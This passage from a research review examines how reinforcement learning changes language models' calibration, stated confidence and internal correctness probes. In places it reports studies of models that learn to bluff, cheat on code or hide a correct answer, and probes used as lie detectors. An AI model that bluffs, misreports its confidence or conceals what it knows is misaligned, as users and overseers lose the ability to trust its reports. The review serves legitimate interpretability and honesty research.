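The paper's description of these curves doesn't specify the source of the confidence, but its main results suggest that it was token probability. The two PCE values match the token-probability averages over five mathematics benchmarks, although the text attributes them to AIME 2024 alone. The paper's formula multiplies the token probabilities, so a 1,000-token solution would need a typical token probability of about 0.99998 to reach a confidence of 0.98. The curve is easier to explain if confidence was the average token probability,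 or the product over the final answer alone.

| Source of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probability | After GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence | Before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence | After GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

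The increase in PCE is the only sign in the table that calibration got worse, and it applies only to token probability. It is also hard to interpret, because the reported values don't fit the paper's definition. PCE as defined leaves out some of the terms in ECE, so it can't be larger than ECE, but after GRPO the reported PCE is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The researchers may have averaged over the overconfident bins alone. In that case, answers in those bins became more overconfident while the average calibration error over all answers fell.

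Stated confidence probably rose too. If a model is overconfident across the whole scale, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 0.90 before training and 0.95 after. Average overconfidence still shrank because accuracy rose more, by 11 points. The clearer loss is in ranking, since AUROC fell for both sources.

The decline in ranking may be specific to mathematics. After a separate GRPO run on programming tasks, AUROC rose from 0.634 to 0.693 on one version of the LiveCodeBench benchmark, from 0.659 to 0.788 on another, and from 0.802 to 0.821 on the easier HumanEval+. The programming results also don't identify the source of the confidence scores. Both runs started from a released Qwen3 model that had already been post-trained, so they show the effect of additional RLVR, not of first exposure to it.

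### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same data

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct separately with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, using the same data and 1,600 steps for each. The data covered seven tasks, including multiple-choice questions, news classification, trivia and school mathematics.

The researchers measured output-distribution confidence in two ways. For tasks with fixed options, they divided the probability of the chosen option by the total probability of all the options. For open-ended tasks, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and computed

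$$\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})},$$

which is close to the P(True) measure described earlier. The model never stated a percentage.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| With GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| With DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

GRPO left average AUROC almost unchanged and slightly improved average ECE, which the researchers attribute to higher accuracy. The paper's abstract describes both GRPO and DPO as degrading confidence, but these averages don't support that for GRPO. DPO did lower average AUROC, though only by 0.021. Results also varied by task. After GRPO, AUROC fell from 0.750 to 0.700 on news classification and rose from 0.829 to 0.869 on trivia.

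Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about RLVR. The released model had already been trained with GRPO, so its miscalibration may have been present from the start, and the study includes no base model to check this. The training data also included the "is this answer correct?" questions, so GRPO probably rewarded correct Yes and No replies, whereas an ordinary correctness reward does not score the model's assessment of its answer.

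Xie and colleagues propose supervised fine-tuning to repair models after reinforcement learning. For open-ended tasks, the model generates its own solutions, and the researchers keep the correct ones for training. Training on these solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, while training on the dataset's original solutions lowered it to 83.1%.

The repair made confidence more useful in a system that looks up documents only when the model is unsure. With the released model, increasing the confidence threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 raised the share of trivia questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%, because few confidence values fell between those limits. With the repaired model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the system ran a search on 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain from searching every time.

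These are good results, but the word "restore" may be too strong. The fine-tuning used correctness labels from the same tasks as the test, much as a correctness probe does, so it may have taught the model something new about those tasks instead of recovering calibration that reinforcement learning had removed. Rescaling the released model's probabilities on the same labels could also have lowered its ECE without fine-tuning, though it probably would not have produced the full gain in AUROC.

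### What sharper answers do to semantic entropy

Loss of variety can make semantic entropy less useful even when the model's probabilities still rank its answers correctly. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and gives the same wrong answer to another 60% of the time, with the remaining samples for each question all giving one alternative answer. Ten samples all agree 35% of the time on the first question but only 0.6% of the time on the second, so disagreement is a useful warning that the model may be wrong.

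Now suppose that training raises all these probabilities to the tenth power and rescales them. The correct answer's probability becomes almost 1, and the wrong answer's becomes 0.983. Ten samples agree on the correct answer almost every time, but they agree on the wrong one 84% of the time. When the samples for each question all agree, semantic entropy is 0 for both questions. For pairs of questions like these, its AUROC is only about 0.58.

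The probabilities still distinguish the two questions, since 0.983 is lower than a value just below 1, but ten samples are too few to reveal the difference. Xie and colleagues similarly argue for reading probabilities directly, because reinforcement learning sharpens a model's distributions and makes repeated sampling less suitable. A higher sampling temperature might also restore some variety, as the temperature repair of the early RLHF model suggests.

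Neither remedy works if training changes the order of the probabilities as well as their spread. In the mathematics run of Ma and colleagues, token-probability AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.749, which suggests some reordering, although the set of wrong answers also changed. None of these studies measured semantic entropy on the same model before and after RLVR, so the size of the loss in practice is unknown.

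### Reasoning models that state better confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim et al., 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. It was prompted to solve the problem, reason about its confidence, and then choose one of ten labels, each with a range of probabilities. In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure.

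On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct placed more than 80% of its answers in the bins for 85% and 95% confidence, and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 used more of the confidence scale and had an ECE of 0.042, although the two models were almost equally accurate.

The researchers attribute the improvement to slow thinking, their term for considering alternatives, checking work and backtracking. In one example, they cut off the distilled model's reasoning at each token and made it state an answer and a confidence. It always gave the correct answer, "Cleisthenes", but its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles, and rose again when it rejected that alternative. The reasoning gave the model more to base its confidence rating on.

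Further tests support this explanation. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated as they reasoned, while ordinary models did not. Their calibration got worse when the researchers removed the slow-thinking passages. Ordinary models became better calibrated when the prompt included examples of slow thinking. Reasoning explicitly about confidence helped only a little, so most of the benefit seems to come from working on the question.

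Qwen3-32B should provide the cleanest test, because the same weights can answer with or without long reasoning. On TriviaQA, the reported AUROC of its stated confidence rises from 0.650 without reasoning to 0.807 with it, and ECE falls from 0.207 to 0.063. However, the paper's main tables give identical figures in every column for Qwen3 with reasoning and for a separate model, QwQ-32B, which looks like a copying error. If the figures belong to QwQ, they don't show the effect of switching reasoning on.

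These results say little about reinforcement learning on its own, since distilled models can show most of the improvement without it.

### Separating distillation from reinforcement learning

Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, compared ordinary instruction-tuned models, distilled reasoning models and reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning. Two of their comparisons are between a distilled model and the same model with only reinforcement learning added. DeepCoder-14B was trained this way on programming tasks, and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview on mathematics.

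Yoon and colleagues also tested the Skywork model and its distilled starting point, so the two studies together show the effect of the same training step on eight datasets. Each cell in the table lists the distilled model's figure first, then the figure after reinforcement learning. The last two rows come from Yoon and colleagues.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | AUROC of stated confidence |
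|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (mathematics) | 65.7%, 51.3% | 0.240, 0.183 | 0.813, 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 62.6%, 63.6% | 0.217, 0.174 | 0.798, 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 48.1%, 50.4% | 0.352, 0.298 | 0.659, 0.665 |
| LiveBench (reasoning puzzles) | 73.3%, 84.7% | 0.152, 0.074 | 0.777, 0.876 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 7.3%, 6.8% | 0.702, 0.624 | 0.611, 0.615 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 36.3%, 36.2% | 0.483, 0.442 | 0.769, 0.789 |
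| TriviaQA | 72.7%, 73.8% | 0.042, 0.052 | 0.782, 0.795 |
| NonambigQA (factual questions) | 49.1%, 47.0% | 0.195, 0.219 | 0.749, 0.759 |

Reinforcement learning lowered ECE on six of the eight tests and raised AUROC on seven, though many of the changes are small. The two large gains in AUROC were on AIME and reasoning puzzles. Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. On SimpleQA, accuracy was almost unchanged, but average stated confidence (estimated as before by adding accuracy and ECE) fell from roughly 78% to 69%.

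These gains depend on the test. On the mathematical parts of two multiple-choice benchmarks, Yoon and colleagues found that AUROC fell slightly after the same training, from 0.677 to 0.647 on SuperGPQA and from 0.842 to 0.824 on MMLU-Pro. The large increase on AIME is less certain than it looks because the two years tested contain only 60 problems, although the researchers ran each problem five times.

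The effect of reinforcement learning on calibration also depends on the prompt. Zeng and colleagues also had each model answer first and rate its confidence in the answer in a second turn. With that prompt, DeepCoder had a higher ECE than its distilled starting point on all four reasoning benchmarks, for example 0.227 compared with 0.199 on the LiveBench puzzles. The Skywork model was worse than its starting point on one of the four. The paper's conclusion that reinforcement learning gives the best calibration with every prompt is therefore too strong.

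On AIME, distillation made wrong answers easier to identify by their confidence, relative to a random ranking, although Zeng and colleagues report the opposite as a possible drawback. Their score, AUPRC-N, fell from 0.959 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.753 for the distilled model. But a random ranking would score about the same as the share of wrong answers, which fell much further, from 90% to 34%. The distilled model's higher AUROC also suggests that its errors were easier to identify.

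### Training, thinking or task?

The two studies seem to disagree about factual questions. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary ones, while Zeng and colleagues found that the smaller reasoning models were often worse. Since both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and the same distilled model, differences in training can't explain the disagreement.

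| Factual test | Accuracy, distilled | ECE, ordinary | ECE, distilled | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| NonambigQA | 49% | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| FreshQA | 36% | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.732 | 0.769 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.615 | 0.611 |

The distilled model's advantage in ECE shrinks and then reverses as the questions get harder, probably in part because it rarely states a confidence below 55%, as Yoon and colleagues note. This adds little calibration error on TriviaQA, where the model is right 73% of the time, but guarantees a large error on SimpleQA. Its average stated confidence was about 77% on both datasets. The two models' AUROCs differ much less, so the apparent contradiction is mainly about how high the stated confidence is, not which answers receive more of it.

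Different prompts may also explain some of the disagreement. Yoon and colleagues required the models to reason about their confidence and choose from ten ranges, each with a description, while Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage after step-by-step reasoning. The two studies also treated refusals differently. Zeng and colleagues left unanswered questions out of their calibration figures, which favours models that decline the hardest ones. On questions that all three 32-billion-parameter models answered, ECE was 0.591 for the ordinary model, 0.640 for the distilled one and 0.600 for the one trained with reinforcement learning.

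Reasoning length alone doesn't explain the difference. On science questions, Zeng and colleagues found that longer reasoning went with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. ECE showed no clear trend up to about 10,000 tokens and rose modestly beyond that in the smaller models. Calibration could still improve as a model works through a single question. Models write more when a question is hard, so comparing different questions mixes the benefit of longer reasoning with the effect of difficulty.

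The studies suggest that the ability to reason at length accounts for most of the improvement in stated confidence, and that task difficulty largely determines whether that confidence is well calibrated. Reinforcement learning itself has a smaller effect, which can be positive or negative. The effect was mostly positive for the Skywork model, which already reasoned at length, and negative for ranking in the GRPO run of Ma and colleagues, which used Qwen3-8B with long reasoning switched off. This difference in reasoning may explain the opposite results, but the two runs also used different models, training and test prompts. Repeating one GRPO run with and without long reasoning would test this explanation directly.

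### Fewer admissions of ignorance

Reasoning models decline to answer questions much less often. The table shows how many SimpleQA and FreshQA questions each model in the study by Zeng and colleagues left unanswered.

| Model family | Ordinary | Distilled | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 480 | – | 81 |

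In the two smaller families, almost all of the drop in refusals came with distillation, and later reinforcement learning changed little. Correctness rewards may still have contributed indirectly. The distilled models imitated text from DeepSeek-R1, whose own training used outcome rewards, and they may have copied its tendency to answer rather than abstain. They already refused rarely when their own reinforcement learning began, so it could not have reduced refusals much further.

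The additional answers were nearly all wrong. On questions that the ordinary model declined, the smaller reasoning models were right 2% to 4% of the time, yet their average stated confidence was around 70% to 75%. The larger DeepSeek-R1 was right on 11% of the questions that V3 declined, with an average confidence of about 49%. Its ratings reflected the difficulty better, but "I don't know" would still have been more useful to a user on most of those questions.

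## Does the internal signal survive, and does the gap widen?

In Ma and colleagues' GRPO run, stated confidence became almost useless for ranking answers. They didn't measure the activation signal in that run, so we don't know whether the ranking gap between the two widened. Other studies suggest that the activation signal usually survives post-training and can get stronger. But no published study seems to have measured both a probe and stated confidence at the same checkpoints of outcome-reward training, so the evidence for a wider gap is indirect.

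### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can refit a probe on the model's activations after reinforcement learning to check whether the uncertainty information is still there. They can also use a frozen probe, which keeps its weights from before that training, to check whether the information still lies in the same direction.

The two can give very different results. Suppose the activations for right and wrong answers differ by 1.5 standard deviations along one direction, with equal, normally distributed noise in every direction. If training rotates that direction by an angle $\theta$, the frozen probe has

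$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.5\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is 0.86 with no rotation, 0.70 at 60° and 0.5 at 90°, while a refitted probe would score 0.86 every time. A frozen probe that fails is therefore weak evidence that the information has gone, but one that still works is good evidence that it remains in a similar form.

Both patterns occur after reinforcement learning. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a study of models that learn to bluff under verifiable rewards, cites work by Nabi (2026) in which GRPO preserved a refitted probe's accuracy but rotated its direction. In the study's own experiments, a frozen probe still detected the truth in models that had come to give the same verdict every time. Training had therefore separated the output from the activations, since a constant verdict can't distinguish one case from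 another. But the verdict is the model's answer, not its confidence in that answer, so the result doesn't directly measure either of the two gaps.

How well a probe works after reinforcement learning also depends on what it detects. *Honesty Is a Race* also cites Taufeeque et al. (2026), who refitted probes after RLVR on programming tasks. A task-specific probe still distinguished honest code from cheating code, while general deception probes did much worse.

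### Truth directions in base and post-trained models

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with their supervised fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions. Each model read four labelled examples and then had to label a new statement, such as one placing Seattle in France, "true" or "false". The researchers defined each version's truth direction as the difference between its average activations for true and false statements.

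The directions were very similar. The researchers then used each one as a probe, computing it from five sets of statements and testing it on a sixth. The table shows accuracy on the activations of the fully post-trained Llama model.

| Test statements | Probe from the same model | Frozen probe from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% |
| Spanish–English translations | 95.2% | 98.9% |
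| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Symbols of elements | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% |

The base model's direction also worked for steering the post-trained model. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch between "true" and "false", it scored 0.66 to 0.90, compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the post-trained model's own direction.

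The same method did find a change in refusal. Adding the post-trained model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in the test, but adding the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8% of them. Since the method can detect such changes, it is unlikely to have missed one in the truth direction.

Still, the experiment tested true and false statements that the researchers supplied, not the models' own answers. The training that separates both post-trained versions of Llama from the base model also included more than outcome-reward training. The study is some evidence against the idea that post-training in general erases a model's representation of truth, but it can't show how RLVR affects a correctness signal.

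Du and colleagues also examined entropy neurons as one possible cause of the change in output-distribution confidence. These units in the last layers spread out or sharpen the next-token probabilities with little effect on which token comes first, much like a change in temperature. The researchers identified ten in each version, using the size of their output weights and how evenly they affect all tokens. The base and post-trained models mostly shared the same neurons, with similar weights, so Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference in confidence. That conclusion is too strong, because a neuron's effect also depends on how strongly it activates, and the same ten neurons could activate more strongly after training.

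### Self-checking before reinforcement learning

If a base model can already check its answers, outcome rewards could strengthen that ability instead of creating it. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, tested this with Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, one solution is 40 × 14 / 20. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with rewards for a correct answer and the right format. It learned to list its attempts and mark each one "(this works)" or "(not 28)", so the researchers could locate each judgement in the text.

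At that point, linear probes usually separated correct attempts from wrong ones with more than 90% accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model label a wrong attempt as correct, or a correct one as wrong. Much of the check depended on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. When the model reached the target number, 33 of its 576 heads each put at least 10% of their attention on that number. Switching off three of these heads almost always stopped the model from recognising a correct solution, and it kept searching.

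The researchers then gave the base model five worked examples in the same format. Switching off the 33 heads again disrupted the model's checking almost every time, though it sometimes corrected itself later. Switching off only the three had a smaller effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning enhanced an existing mechanism.

The experiment clearly shows that the base model could check its answers in this task. The evidence that training enhanced this ability is weaker, because the researchers chose the three heads for their role in the trained model, and heads chosen for their role in the base model might have had a larger effect on it. Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check because the target is in the prompt, whereas a model recalling the year of a treaty has nothing comparable to match its answer against.

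### Post-training strengthens other influences on the answer

A model's output can also drift away from its internal information because something else influences the output more. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied one such influence, a user's mistaken opinion, using multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could answer reliably. When the user claimed that a wrong option was correct, the model switched to that option on about a third of the questions.

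To find the components responsible, the researchers replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from a prompt without the user's opinion, and measured how far the model's preference moved back. Heads in the earlier layers carried the opinion, while heads from layer 17 onwards retrieved the answer whether or not the user had given an opinion.

The analysis was repeated on the base model. The ten strongest answer-retrieval heads had almost the same average effect in both models (0.118 and 0.117, where 1 would be a full return to the original preference). The ten opinion heads that were strongest in the post-trained model averaged 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base model, but choosing heads by their strength in one model exaggerates the difference. Across all the early heads, the fitted slope was 1.33, an increase of about a third. The prompts also differed slightly,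 because only the post-trained model used a chat format.

Chen and colleagues didn't measure confidence or fit a correctness probe, so their study isn't evidence that either gap widened. It does show how post-training could widen one without damaging the information inside the model. If the same happens with confidence, a habit of sounding sure could influence the rating more while the activation signal stays the same.

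### A correctness probe before and after outcome rewards

The most direct before-and-after test of a correctness probe is a Stanford course project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026). They took a half-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, already fine-tuned on worked solutions, and trained it on Countdown for 100 steps with RLOO, an algorithm that, like GRPO, compares each attempt with others at the same prompt. A correct equation earned 1 point and a readable but wrong one earned 0.1. Accuracy on a 50-problem test rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

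For the probes, they used 406 problems that had not appeared in the reinforcement learning. They fitted separate probes for each checkpoint and each kind of position, using the correctness of the model's next answer as the label.

| Position of the hidden state | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| End of the reasoning, just before the answer | 0.904 | 0.980 |
| Confident phrases such as "this works" or "verified" | 0.887 | 0.852 |
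| Random positions in the reasoning | 0.562 | 0.562 |

The signal at the end of the reasoning became stronger. Average AUROC rose from 0.882 to 0.927 even among attempts at the same problem, so the gain didn't come only from recognising hard problems. A frozen probe from the starting model had an AUROC of 0.953 on the trained one, so the direction had changed little. Using the trained model's probe to choose the best of 16 attempts gave an accuracy of 67.0%, compared with 54.9% for a single attempt, although the same probe failed as a training reward.

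The second row of the table describes the activations at confident phrases. The slight fall means that these activations became a poorer guide to the next answer. The row doesn't measure how well the phrases themselves indicate correctness.

The project also lacks a control that predicts correctness from the reasoning text alone. A program could check whether a solution reaches the target by evaluating the model's arithmetic, so much of the information may be visible in the text. In the trained model, even a count of stock phrases such as "let me" and "step by step" correlated with correctness at 0.32. Training may have strengthened the probe partly by making the reasoning text more informative.

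### Did the model hide a correct answer?

Yeung and Ramaswamy also tested whether outcome rewards had trained the model to conceal information it held internally. They credit this hypothesis to a 2024 paper but list no journal or preprint number for it, so the origin of the hypothesis is uncertain.

During evaluation, the trained model often gave several answers in one attempt. In one problem, it had to make 96 from 76, 61, 49 and 62. It first gave the correct answer, (62 + 61) − 76 + 49, and then replaced it with 76 × 61 / 49, which is about 94.6. If the model's internal signal still reflected the first answer, a probe might give a high score even as the model wrote the incorrect second one.

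| First and last answer | Attempts | Probe score at the first | Probe score at the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 2,983 | 0.874 | 0.823 |
| Right, then wrong | 490 | 0.856 | 0.154 |
| Wrong, then right | 150 | 0.156 | 0.580 |
| Both wrong | 1,835 | 0.084 | 0.088 |

The score fell to 0.154 when the model abandoned a correct answer, close to the score for attempts that were wrong throughout. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the activations kept no trace of the earlier correct answer.

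The data show only that this probe found no trace of a memory of the first answer. The researchers had trained it to predict whether the next answer would be correct, so it should score low before a wrong answer. Detecting a memory of the first answer would require a probe trained on whether an earlier answer was right. The extra answers also resulted from a quirk of the evaluation. In training, every attempt stopped after one answer, but a mismatch in the end-of-text marker let the model continue during testing. The switch from right to wrong therefore happened in text that training had never rewarded.

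The steering result is also limited. The researchers added the probe's direction to the activations at the end of the reasoning in 97 attempts and compared the effect with that of random directions. The differences in accuracy were −7, +2 and −3 percentage points at three steering strengths, which they interpret as no effect. But the standard error of each difference is about 7 points, so the test could easily miss a moderate effect. The reasoning may also contain the equation by that point, which would leave little for steering to change. Lee and colleagues steered their model while it was judging an attempt, which may be why they found an effect.

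A larger model with 1.5 billion parameters had a probe AUROC of 0.974 after the same training, but the project doesn't report its AUROC before training. It also has no measurements of stated confidence for either model. Two attempts to get ratings from the small model failed because it treated every request as a new Countdown problem. The project is therefore evidence that outcome rewards can strengthen the activation signal, at least in a very small model on one task, but it doesn't show whether the model's stated confidence also improved.

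### A forecaster with a level gap but no ranking gap

Sarfati and colleagues compared a probe of their forecasting model's internal signal with the model's stated probabilities. They say the model was produced by RLVR-style training on Qwen3-8B. The probe was better calibrated than the stated probabilities but ranked forecasts no better, so at least one model has no ranking gap between its internal signal and its stated confidence after reinforcement learning.

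But its training probably did more than reward correct answers. The forecasting prompt describes a reward that depends on the model's stated probability $p$, with a score of $-(1-p)^2$ for a correct answer and $-1-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected score is highest at $p = q$. Training on this score would therefore directly reward the model for using any information it has about its accuracy when it states a probability, which a reward for correctness alone would not do.

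The level gap depends partly on the design of the probe. The researchers tried every layer and three ways of pooling tokens. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, ranked forecasts well but was persistently overconfident. They chose covariance pooling, which uses how activations vary together across the text, because it was better calibrated. They didn't use labelled data to rescale the forecaster's stated probabilities, so the level gap in a fair comparison may be smaller than the measured 0.049.

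A gap between internal signals and expressed confidence also isn't specific to reinforcement learning. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) found that when probes outperformed a model's own outputs, it was often because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers.

The two GLM models, which had no special training for forecasting in this study, had much larger level gaps. GLM-4.5-Air also had a clear ranking gap, of 0.110 after the researchers excluded attempts that revealed a probability during the reasoning. The forecaster may have started with a ranking gap that its training closed, but this comparison can't establish that, because the GLM models come from a different developer and answered prompts with different news articles.

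The forecaster's stated confidence became less reliable on unfamiliar questions. On one set based on Al Jazeera news, its AUROC was only 0.587 and its ECE was 0.178, while the probe's ECE was 0.140. On a set of sports questions, the ECEs were closer, at 0.089 for stated confidence and 0.064 for the probe.

### What the forecaster's signals depend on

The forecaster's stated confidence didn't simply reflect how often its sampled answers agreed. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of samples that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%, but average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Accuracy was about 37% at temperatures up to 1.6.

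The forecaster's confidence also didn't depend much on written reasoning. When the researchers made a 32-billion-parameter version answer immediately, its stated confidence had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its confidence after reasoning. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. In the smaller version, a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, had an AUROC of about 0.76. By contrast, the general reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested became better calibrated as they reasoned.

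One reason may be that success depended heavily on the news articles in the prompt. When the articles mentioned the correct answer, the 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% otherwise. A probe could therefore predict success fairly well by detecting whether the articles contained a likely answer, and a separate model given the same articles might predict it equally well.

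The researchers also removed one article at a time. In 460 cases, this changed the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points, yet in 107 of them the written reasoning showed no change beyond ordinary sampling variation. In those 107 cases, the reasoning left out the article's influence, but the stated probability reflected it, and the probe's score moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. The probe's score was therefore mostly consistent with the model's stated confidence, although Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector.

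### Mathematics before and after calibration-aware training

Sarfati and colleagues compared the same model before and after training only once. They trained Qwen3-8B with DCPO, a method from Ma and colleagues that rewards the reasoning for reaching correct answers and the stated confidence for being calibrated. They then fitted a separate probe to each version, using activations from just before the final answer, and tested both on 580 attempts at 145 competition problems.

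| Model | Probe AUROC | Best other AUROC | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DCPO | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.143 |
| After DCPO | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.064 |

The probe's lead shrank by more than half because the other signal improved by 0.113 and the probe by only 0.035. The intervals for the original lead (0.090 to 0.197) and the smaller one (0.023 to 0.109) overlap slightly, so the size of the change is uncertain.

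These two results can't show what outcome rewards do on their own, because DCPO also rewards calibration, which is meant to close the gap, and the study has no version trained only on correctness. The two models also weren't measured the same way, since the researchers asked only the trained model for a confidence rating. Some of the problems used to fit the probe came from the same pool as the reinforcement learning data, which could affect the trained model's activations on them.

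The "best other" signal in both rows is token probability, not stated confidence, so the table shows that activations outperform the output distribution by less after training. Stated confidence was one of the alternatives for the trained model, so its AUROC was at most 0.865 and the ranking gap was at least 0.064. It was not measured for the starting model, so the change in the ranking gap is unknown.

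The trained model's level gap, however, reversed when the researchers used labelled answers to rescale its stated confidence. ECE was then 0.125 for stated confidence and 0.143 for the probe. This supports the earlier warning that a probe's advantage in calibration can come from its labels.

### Has any run measured both signals throughout?

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) comes closest to a continuous record, but only of stated confidence. It describes 437 steps of GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered trivia questions, with a reward for correctness plus a Brier term for stated confidence. Average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81 from one stretch of training to the next. ECE therefore depended almost entirely on accuracy. In the first 43 steps, for example, confidence was 0.917, accuracy was 0.723,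 and ECE was the difference, 0.194. AUROC moved between 0.66 and 0.75 without a clear trend.

These runs show that stated confidence can stay almost fixed through hundreds of updates, even when the reward penalises overconfidence. The researchers describe the runs as lightly tuned, so they don't rule out that such a reward could work. If the activation signal had improved over those steps, the ranking gap would probably have widened, but the figures for the run include no probe results to show whether it did.

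Comparisons of finished models can't provide this missing evidence, even when they find a large gap. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Qwen2-VL had an AUROC of 0.92 for token probability and 0.49 for stated confidence on undamaged photographs. But it labelled 99 of 100 photographs correctly, so both figures depend on a single mistake. With heavy motion blur, it made seven mistakes, and the AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.57. The difference may be real, but it doesn't involve activations, and the comparison doesn't show which stage of training produced it.

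The separate results suggest, cautiously, that the ranking gap probably widened in Ma and colleagues' GRPO run. The AUROC of stated confidence fell by 0.077, so the gap widened unless the probe's AUROC fell by at least as much. That seems unlikely, because Du and colleagues found no comparable loss after ordinary post-training, and the Countdown probe gained 0.076 under outcome rewards. We can't infer the direction for the Skywork model, whose stated confidence ranked answers better after reinforcement learning on seven of eight tests. Its gap could have narrowed, or it could have widened if the signal in its activations improved even more.

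The table lists what each study compared and what it shows about the two gaps.

| Study | Training | Measured | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Base models and their post-trained versions | Truth directions for supplied statements | Not measured; the signal survived |
| Lee and colleagues | Base model, then outcome and format rewards | Components that check answers | Not measured; the base model already had them |
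| Chen and colleagues | Base model and its post-trained version | Heads that carry opinions or retrieve answers | Not measured; opinion heads became stronger |
| *Honesty Is a Race* | Verifiable rewards | Frozen probe and the model's verdicts | Verdicts collapsed while the probe still worked; no stated confidence |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy | Outcome rewards, 0.5B model | Correctness probe | Probe AUROC rose by 0.076; stated confidence unknown |
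| Ma and colleagues | GRPO on mathematics | Stated confidence and token probability | Stated AUROC fell by 0.077; probe unknown |
| Zeng and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues (Skywork) | Reinforcement learning after distillation | Stated confidence | Stated AUROC rose on seven of eight tests; probe unknown |
| *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* | GRPO with a calibration term | Stated confidence | Average confidence barely moved; probe unknown |
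| Sarfati and colleagues, forecaster | Finished model only | Probe and stated confidence | Level gap of 0.049, no ranking gap; change unknown |
| Sarfati and colleagues, GLM models | Finished models only | Probe and stated confidence | Level gap in both, clear ranking gap in one; change unknown |
| Sarfati and colleagues, mathematics | Before and after calibration-aware training | Probe and token probability; stated confidence only afterwards | Probe's lead over token probability fell from 0.143 to 0.064 |

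## Can training make stated confidence match the internal signal?

Rewarding only correct answers does not constrain the confidence a model states, so several groups have trained models with a reward that also depends on stated confidence. These models usually state much better calibrated confidence than models trained only on correctness. It is harder to establish whether they base that confidence on the information that a probe would find in their activations.

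### Adding a calibration penalty to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, propose a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and then states a probability $q$. Its reward is a correctness score minus a Brier penalty:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A correct answer therefore earns $1 - (1-q)^2$, and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If $p$ is the answer's chance of being right, the expected reward is

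$$p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

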